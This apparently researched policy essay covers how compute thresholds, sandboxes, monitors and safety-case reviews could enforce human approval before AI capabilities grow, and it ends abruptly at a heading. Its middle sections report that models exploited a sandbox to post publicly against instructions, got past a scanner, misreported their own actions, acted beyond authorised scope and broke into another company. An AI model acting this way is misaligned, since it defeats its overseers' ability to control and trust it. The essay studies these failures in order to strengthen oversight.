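# Enforcing Human Approval of AI Capability Growth Through Compute and Infrastructure Controls

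## What it means to enforce approval from outside the model

An approval gate is a point in an AI system's development that nobody can pass until a named authority gives permission. When the gate applies to the growth of a system's capabilities, the developer or the system itself reports what the system can now do, work stops while people examine the report, and work resumes only if they agree.

AI companies have started to propose such gates for themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most capable models learns by trial and reward. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They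 proposed limits on how far AI may outstrip people, which could loosen over time, and a requirement that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at each successive capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

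One way to fill that gap is to train the model to stop and ask for permission without being forced to. This relies on the model's disposition, which is what it tends to do as a result of its training. The other way is to make the model unable to proceed without permission, such as by having the chips not start the job or the storage system not release the files the job needs. This is an external control, which works through hardware, software, networks or people, regardless of the model's disposition.

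Developers use both the model's disposition and external controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists three safeguards at OpenAI: alignment (training a model to act as people intend), monitoring, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. Alignment shapes the model's disposition, while security measures are external. Monitoring is also external to the model being watched, though the monitor is often another model with its own disposition. Tighter security significantly delayed OpenAI's research, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A good disposition adds little overhead and stays with the model wherever it runs, so developers have a reason to rely on it.

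### Corrigibility, and the trouble with checking for it

*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist being switched off or given different preferences. The paper studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it builds. None of the proposals the paper examines meets all these conditions, and it leaves the problem "wide-open".

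A small calculation, with a request for approval in place of the button, shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose an agent's objective gives value V to a finished task and nothing to an unfinished one, and reviewers approve with probability p. Asking is worth pV and going ahead without asking is worth V, so the agent does better by not asking whenever p is below 1. A designer can add a reward r for stopping after a refusal, which makes asking worth pV + (1 − p)r. If r is smaller than V, the agent still does better by not asking. If r is larger than V, it gains by provoking a refusal. If r equals V, it is indifferent, and its objective gives it no reason to keep the approval process working.

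An external control that blocks unapproved attempts with probability q reduces the value of going ahead without approval to (1 − q)V. Asking for approval is the better choice once q exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability that reviewers approve. The control therefore has to be more reliable when approval is less likely. If reviewers approve nine requests in ten, stopping one attempt in five is enough, but if they approve one in twenty, the control has to stop more than 95% of attempts.

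Today's models do not carry a written objective of this kind, and the calculation is only a guide to incentives. Their dispositions come from training, and people have to discover them by testing, but test conditions never fully match those of use. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track whether this happens and set thresholds at which it blocks further work. A disposition also belongs to one version of a model, and an approval gate guards a step that will change the model, so even excellent evidence about the version before the step is only indirect evidence about the version after it.

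The effort that goes into a serious check gives some idea of the difficulty. In November 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts. The team is to assess four claims:

- that training did not reward subversion
- that strong tests do not bring it out
- that models have not attempted it in internal use
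- that the reasoning behind it would be detectable

Apollo has said that its reports will also list the questions it could not assess.

One serious objection to external controls is that they may weaken as AI systems get stronger. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, warns that a highly advanced autonomous system may be difficult to shut down or modify without its cooperation. If that is right, control would eventually depend entirely on the system's disposition. This seems a good reason to keep working on dispositions, but it does not make them any easier to verify in the meantime, and two cases from 2026 show how they fall short in practice.

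### Two models that went ahead

The first case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and had let some staff use it under monitoring. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's rules, entrants post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. Its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what its code could reach, blocked it from posting there, so it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

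In another episode, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got past the scanner and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so.

The speedrun case looks more like a bad choice between two conflicting instructions than defiance. The difference doesn't matter for an approval gate, because the result became public either way. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and they built later records on it.

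OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows each session as a whole and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention. These are the company's own findings, and the replay was small. Even so, much of the repair consisted of external control, through a monitor that could interrupt the model, and not only of better training.

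The second case concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, CNA carried a Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which said that OpenAI had dropped the release. In alignment tests the model had shown more deception than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

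This is close to a direct test of the disposition that an approval gate would need, and the newer model did worse on it than the older one. Developers' training goals may explain why. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the newer model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. Having to ask for approval is also an obstacle to completing a task.

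The decision also shows that a release gate does not cover further development, since OpenAI withheld the product but kept refining the underlying model. A gate on capability growth would have to apply earlier, during training.

### Where a gate could stand

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The software periodically saves a copy of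 the weights, called a checkpoint, from which the same run can resume or a new one can start. All this happens on a training cluster, which consists of thousands of connected chips with their storage and networks.

Reinforcement learning also brings an agent into the cluster, meaning a model that takes actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps. A model learning to program has to run programs, so it acts inside the infrastructure that is training it, though a sandbox separates the two. Finished models also work there as research assistants. The speedrun model was one of these, assigned to train another model. In an ordinary run, people alone decide whether training continues. The model's disposition starts to matter once agents have enough access to start or extend runs themselves.

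This layout offers several places for a gate:

- At the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. A run without permission gets no chips.
- At the store of weights. A run cannot resume if it cannot load its last checkpoint.
- Inside the run, which halts at a set point until a new permission arrives.
- In the chips, which can refuse to work without a valid licence.

The network boundary keeps weights and agents where the other gates apply, but it does not determine whether a run continues.

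The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a gate of this kind already in use at OpenAI, a central service called Control Room. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it requests permission from the service, which refuses if someone has stopped the job. If the service itself breaks down, it fails closed, meaning that every request stays blocked until the service returns. What a gate can stop depends partly on where it is placed. A gate at this point can halt reinforcement learning, which constantly needs fresh output from the model, but probably not pretraining on existing text, which needs none.

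### Three parties with reasons to get past it

The first is a developer in a hurry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and its rival Anthropic taking different positions on whether to slow down while both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. California's attorney general has sued, alleging that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has ruled on the allegation. A developer does not need to break in, because it owns the cluster, employs the administrators and usually appoints the gatekeeper. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and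 a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A gate meant to stop the developer therefore needs some part that the developer cannot operate alone.

An outside thief wants the model's weights. AI News reported that Altman said of a planned open release in 2025 that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", and the same is true of stolen weights. Gates on the original cluster can't control a copy running on someone else's chips, though a gate built into those chips might.

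An AI agent working inside the infrastructure could also evade controls. Unlike a thief, it already has access, because its work requires real permissions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model's evasion of its developer's controls as a form of loss of control, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI has taken measures against this kind of insider. After the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it reduced standing privileges in its research clusters and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security.

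The parties can overlap. The gate treats an agent that obtains an administrator's credentials as the developer, and an agent that copies the weights out is stealing them, just as a human thief would.

### Three tests for a security check

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a study of how to make that safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) distinguished outside penetrators, whom a barrier around the system can keep out, from malicious users, who are insiders with legitimate access and write programs on the machine. Because a barrier can't stop malicious users, the defence has to be in whatever controls the running of programs, and has to limit each program to what an external authority has allowed its user to do.

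Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempted access against a table. The table has a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or other program. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that item, such as read, write or run it. For an approval gate, the rows would be training jobs and agents, the columns would be chips, checkpoints and network connections, and an approval would be an entry in a cell.

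The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

1. It is tamper-proof. If a user can alter the check, its verdicts mean nothing.
2. It is always invoked. If some programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security system and have to meet the same requirements.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two.

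Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write data the program had to call on the operating system's supervisor. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the check, it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As for tampering, a number of test attacks on the system had already succeeded.

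The third requirement matters because organisations often test security by hiring a team to break in. Anderson pointed out that such a team can reveal flaws but cannot show that there are none. If the team fails, it remains unknown whether the system is secure. Only a mechanism small enough to analyse completely avoids this problem.

A trained disposition does badly on all three requirements. Further training can alter it, and anyone who steals the weights can do that training. It is not reliably in force, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. It is also spread across too many weights for anyone to analyse completely, which leaves testers in the same position as Anderson's break-in team. External controls can in principle meet all three requirements, but many are as large and as full of exceptions as GCOS III was.

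Anderson also listed the conditions the monitor depends on: the system correctly identifies who is making each request, guards and locks protect the machine, the lines to it are secure, and the hardware works. The monitor also depends on the table being correct. If the authority approves a run it should have refused, even a flawless monitor will let that run through.

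## Deciding which steps need approval

An approval gate needs a trigger, a condition by which the developer and the authority know that the next step requires permission. The trigger must be measurable, preferably before the step begins, because an authority that learns of a training run only after it ends can control only how the finished model is used. Developers and lawmakers have four candidates: the computing power (compute) used in training, what the model can do in tests, a change in the model's access or deployment, and the share of AI research that AI systems carry out.

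| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, before they start | Growth from better methods, tools or longer reasoning |
| Measured capability | Tested abilities, however the model got them | Abilities nobody tests for, and growth between tests |
| Change in access or deployment | The same model reaching new people, tools or networks | Growth while the model stays where it is |
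| AI's share of AI research | Conditions in which progress could speed up | Which particular run needs review |

### Estimating the compute of a run

A common estimate of the compute needed for pretraining is C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

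Developers can also calculate the same number from the hardware, by multiplying the cluster's speed by the length of the run. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but reach 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finishes the run in about 35 days. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include both a hardware-based and an architecture-based method. Developers choose N and D and reserve the chips before they start, so they can make either estimate in advance.

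A sparse model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so N has to be the number of these active parameters. If our example model used only 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, training on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute tenfold.

The formula is a much less complete measure of compute for reinforcement learning, where a model writes attempts at about 2N operations per token and trains on some of them at about 6N. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and trains on a quarter of them, the writing takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training 1.5 × 10²⁴. Applying 6ND to the training tokens would miss more than half of that total, plus any compute used by a separate model to grade the attempts. The formula also leaves out inference, the running of a finished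 model. A model may solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before it answers, with no change in its training compute.

### What the thresholds in current law trigger

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the same class because of its capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They must also assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks.

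California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Anyone who deploys such a model must publish a transparency report by the time of deployment. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, so it knows early that it has this status.

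New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Its duties largely match California's, but it also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That rule is a little like an approval requirement, but the Act doesn't make filing depend on whether the next training run is safe. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the responsible office can ask for more. In all three jurisdictions, crossing the compute threshold triggers paperwork and risk management, but developers don't have to wait for permission to train.

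The laws also count later training. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds up the compute of all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material). California and New York add the compute of any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original run. A developer that starts from a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the states' threshold, although neither run would do so alone. The states' definition leaves open whether the total includes the compute a model uses to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning.

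Using cumulative compute to trigger approval has a weakness, because a model crosses a fixed threshold only once. Every later version is also above the threshold, so the total doesn't show which additions need a new decision. Requiring approval for growth would take a rule about increments. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. An authority could adapt either rule to require fresh approval each time a model's total compute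 grows by a set amount or fraction.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If this algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model as good as the one in our example needs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three. The compute needed falls below the American threshold after two months because it started just above it. The table shows how these results change with the rate.

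| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Time until below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 6 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| 16 times | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²³ | 11 months |
| 60 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 7 months |

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was roughly five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) placed many benchmarks on a single scale and got higher estimates, though they were still broadly consistent with earlier work.

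Aaron Scher, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, got much higher numbers the same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he estimated how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen. The median across score levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Scher presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Part of the gap probably comes from what each study measured. The 2024 paper was about pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect later training, including the imitation of larger models, and developers may tune small models to do well on popular tests. It would be rash to set a threshold on the assumption that either three or 60 is right.

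The largest training runs have been growing more than fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a leading developer whose largest run is 1.2 × 10²⁶ will be training one of about 2 × 10²⁷ two years later. A fixed threshold still covers the leading developers, but it also covers a growing number of others who are only repeating what the leaders did earlier. It misses smaller runs that reach capabilities which once required a run above the threshold.

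The European Commission may amend the EU's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Choosing the new threshold is harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given level with less compute than the previous best, the regulator lowers the threshold accordingly. The paper also suggests a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But regulators can respond to a more efficient model only after it exists and they know about it, and the developer that found the method has a strong commercial reason to keep it secret.

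### Growth without a large run

As training becomes more efficient, a smaller run can produce a system as capable as one from a larger run. A developer can also make a system more capable with little or no further training.

- It can give the model better tools, such as a way to search a codebase, store notes or check its own work. The weights do not change at all.
- It can spend more on inference, by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies on one problem and keeping the best result.
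- It can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Much of the expensive discovery took place in the larger model's training, so the small model's own run can be cheap.
- It can make many small runs. A hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP add up to 10²⁶, and none of them is large.
- It can discover a better algorithm and use it in the next run, which then improves by more than its compute would suggest.

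Cumulative counting helps with only some of this. The laws add up the compute from the hundred small runs if they train the same model one after another, but not if they are experiments on separate models, even when each experiment teaches the researchers something about how to train the next model. Under the EU's rules, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards a model's total, which covers part of the compute used in distillation. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

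New York's legislature initially tried to address distillation directly. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version of the act also covered smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended text drops this provision and keeps only the 10²⁶ test, which aligns it with California but leaves out distilled models trained with less compute.

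### Compute as a first filter

Despite these gaps, an authority has good reason to look at compute first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper recommends using compute to decide which models to examine, then using evaluations and risk assessments to determine what precautions each one needs.

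Verification matters most if the developer is one of the parties the approval gate has to restrain. A company can dispute whether a model is dangerous more easily than it can dispute how long 100,000 chips were running. Compute is also easier to trace than software ideas because chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Future chips might report how much compute they have used.

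Al Ramiah and colleagues would give compute a stronger role by making runs above the threshold impossible during a pause, whatever the model's test results. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of. This argument has force, because a regulator that waits for a test to reveal a specific danger depends on someone having designed the right test. But letting compute settle the whole decision makes its errors more serious, since a large but harmless run would be banned rather than just delayed by a review. Neither approach addresses a dangerous run that stays below the threshold.

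In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might need further legislation. A developer can also plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models and runs, but reviewers would also have to spend time on many ordinary runs.

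Some proposals measure cluster capacity instead. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second as a figure in regulatory proposals. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and complete our example run in two weeks. A capacity rule would let an authority identify where large runs could happen without relying on the developer's forecast for each run. But it would not distinguish training from heavy customer use, so it seems more useful for deciding which sites need controls than which runs need approval.

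### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger is meant to catch a dangerous model no matter how its developer made it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses this kind of trigger and, according to OpenAI's governance framework, does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" level in a risk category may not be deployed until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Only the "Critical" level directly affects further training, because OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

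The difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. OpenAI announced that preliminary cybersecurity test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, at which a model can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal. It introduced stricter security controls without waiting for a firm result. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty in a trigger. If restrictions applied only after a developer had proved that a model was dangerous, the developer could continue without them while testing was incomplete.

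OpenAI also adopted a trigger based on an existing model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher", referring to its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring had previously concentrated on the runs and internal deployments that the company considered riskiest, and did not cover all training with tools. Under the new rule, a small, efficiently trained model needs the same monitoring as a large one if it is as capable as Sol. After its finding about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of that model with tools, including uses outside training and testing.

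The rule triggers monitoring, not approval, but an authority could require approval under the same condition. It would first have to define what counts as being as capable as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates Sol High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. Another model might be worse than Sol at most things but better at finding security flaws. OpenAI's August post did not specify which tests determine whether a model is as capable as Sol. However, OpenAI applied its strictest security to specialised cyber models as well as to Astra, which suggests that a single overall level was not enough.

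Good tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the problems or their solutions in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than Sol on the new version. The original test also needed replacing because it can't register any improvement beyond a perfect score, so a gate tied to that score would never trigger again.

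A capability trigger therefore depends on fresh tests, on testers who give the model the tools and time it needs to show what it can do, and on the model not deliberately underperforming. It also depends on when the tests are run, because a test can detect a dangerous ability only after at least one stored checkpoint has it. Developers can limit this delay by pausing training after a set amount of compute and testing the latest checkpoint before they continue. Compute's weakness as a measure of danger matters less when it is used to schedule tests. Reinforcement learning probably calls for shorter intervals between tests than pretraining, because a fairly small amount of it may add a new skill.

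### Changes in access and AI's share of research

A model can become more dangerous without learning anything if it gains access to the internet or a company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxed environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before advancing from one stage to the next. Developers can easily recognise these steps because someone has to open an account, change a network rule or publish a product.

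The American state laws define deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a new model throughout its own research without having to publish the transparency report that a release requires, although a large developer still has to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. OpenAI's stages close this gap, but its review at the end of the research stage comes too late to control capability growth during that stage. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models.

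OpenAI has since added a trigger that applies within the research stage, regardless of a job's size. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the job is acceptably safe. This rule covers small training runs and experiments that would fall below any compute threshold. But the company still decides how broad a safety case may be. If one case covers hundreds of similar jobs, reviewers may approve a kind of work once and never see how much the model has improved while doing it.

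AI systems' share of AI research is the least developed of the triggers. It matters because models that do much of the research could find better algorithms and set up new runs faster than people can review them. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI judges by the kind of task a system can do. It claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have reached an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

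An authority could not substitute one company's measure for the other's, because one is a share of all research work and the other is the length of a task. Neither figure comes from an independent measurement, and a developer facing a limit could change what it counts as leading a project. A high share also doesn't necessarily mean fast progress, because the AI-led projects may be the less important ones. The share might still help set the review schedule. If AI systems are doing a growing part of the research, an authority has reason to demand capability tests more often, even when it can't trace the change to any single run.

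## Setting up the approval of a training run

When a planned training run meets the trigger for approval, someone has to apply, supply evidence and answer objections before an authority decides. The authority then has to set conditions and say when its permission ends. OpenAI described such a procedure in guidelines it published on 28 September 2026. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but, as The Indian Express points out, not internal or external deployment.

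### From application to expiry

OpenAI wants documentation before a training run starts or continues, and hopes that this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and defines them as arguments about deploying a system in a given context.

A training run fits this definition awkwardly because the model in question does not exist yet. The team can only argue from earlier checkpoints, smaller runs, and safeguards that should hold even if the new model turns out worse than expected. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security reported. It restarted the run on 28 August, according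 to its *Path to Astra*. Evidence from small runs is weakest for the abilities that matter most, those that may appear only in a larger run. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for a similar reason, because each new level of capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains what the documentation has to cover.

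- On alignment, the team reviews its training data by hand and with software, and uses agents to find and repair flawed tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating.
- On containment, it secures both the sandboxes and the research infrastructure that hosts them, and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses.
- On monitoring, it shows that its monitors catch the known kinds of misbehaviour with high recall, meaning that they miss few cases even if they raise some false alarms.

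Two of the measures in The Indian Express protect the evidence. Agent transcripts go into write-once storage, so neither agents nor engineers can edit them later. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because training could then reward reasoning that looks good to the graders and make it less useful to the people and programs that monitor it.

After the team finishes its case, another team member writes a dissenting report on flaws in the argument, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

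If each of three reviewers can veto a training run, a flawed run is approved only when all three overlook the flaw. As a rough illustration, suppose each reviewer overlooks a fatal flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then overlook it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Individual vetoes also delay sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses a sound run 10% of the time, again independently, 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of sound runs would receive at least one veto.

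The reviewers are unlikely to be independent, though, because they all read the same safety case. Suppose the case omits the decisive fact for one flawed run in five, so no reader could spot the problem. The share of flawed runs that get through then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%. A fourth reviewer would lower this only to about 21%. Someone who examines the underlying evidence would help far more. This is the best argument for the dissenting report and for another part of the guidelines, which gives auditors enough access to check the case's claims and lets internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, read the case.

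In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds this power alone. OpenAI's guidelines instead try to correct managers' incentives by making the senior leader in charge of a run directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by counting this in performance reviews.

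Approval also depends on the facts in the case staying true. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the guidelines call for a ready plan to pause every affected run. But an organisation has to decide which events count. Zvi wants an attempted violation to count as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right for an approval gate, because a strong sandbox could otherwise hide the model's repeated attempts to escape.

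Conditions of this kind work only if somebody notices the event. With an expiry date or a compute limit, the run stops automatically unless the approvers approve it again. For reinforcement learning, a short permission followed by new tests also makes it easier to argue about a model that does not exist yet, because each application covers a smaller change.

### What OpenAI has put into practice

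The guidelines set out good practice. OpenAI was reportedly applying them internally and expected to keep changing them. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

That post also said that as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release, reviewers assess whether all the protections together are sufficient for its capabilities and access. During training, when a model's alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains access to more people and systems, its alignment and the controls in the surrounding product matter more. A model could therefore pass the research review and fail the next one without having changed.

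OpenAI's post says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and that the board committee may oversee them, which leaves some discretion about which decisions reach either body. The table separates the firmer parts of the system from the less firm ones as of November 2026.

| Part of the procedure | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety review between research, internal use and release | In use, by OpenAI's account |
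| Alignment evaluation before wider internal use | Mandatory for Astra |
| Safety cases for training | Introduced, though the full standard remains an aspiration |
| Dissenting report, individual vetoes, auditors' access | Guidelines that OpenAI began to implement in September |
| Halt to development at the Critical level | Written into a voluntary framework that OpenAI is revising |

The alignment evaluation comes from *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The last row refers to the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

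### Turning a signature into a gate

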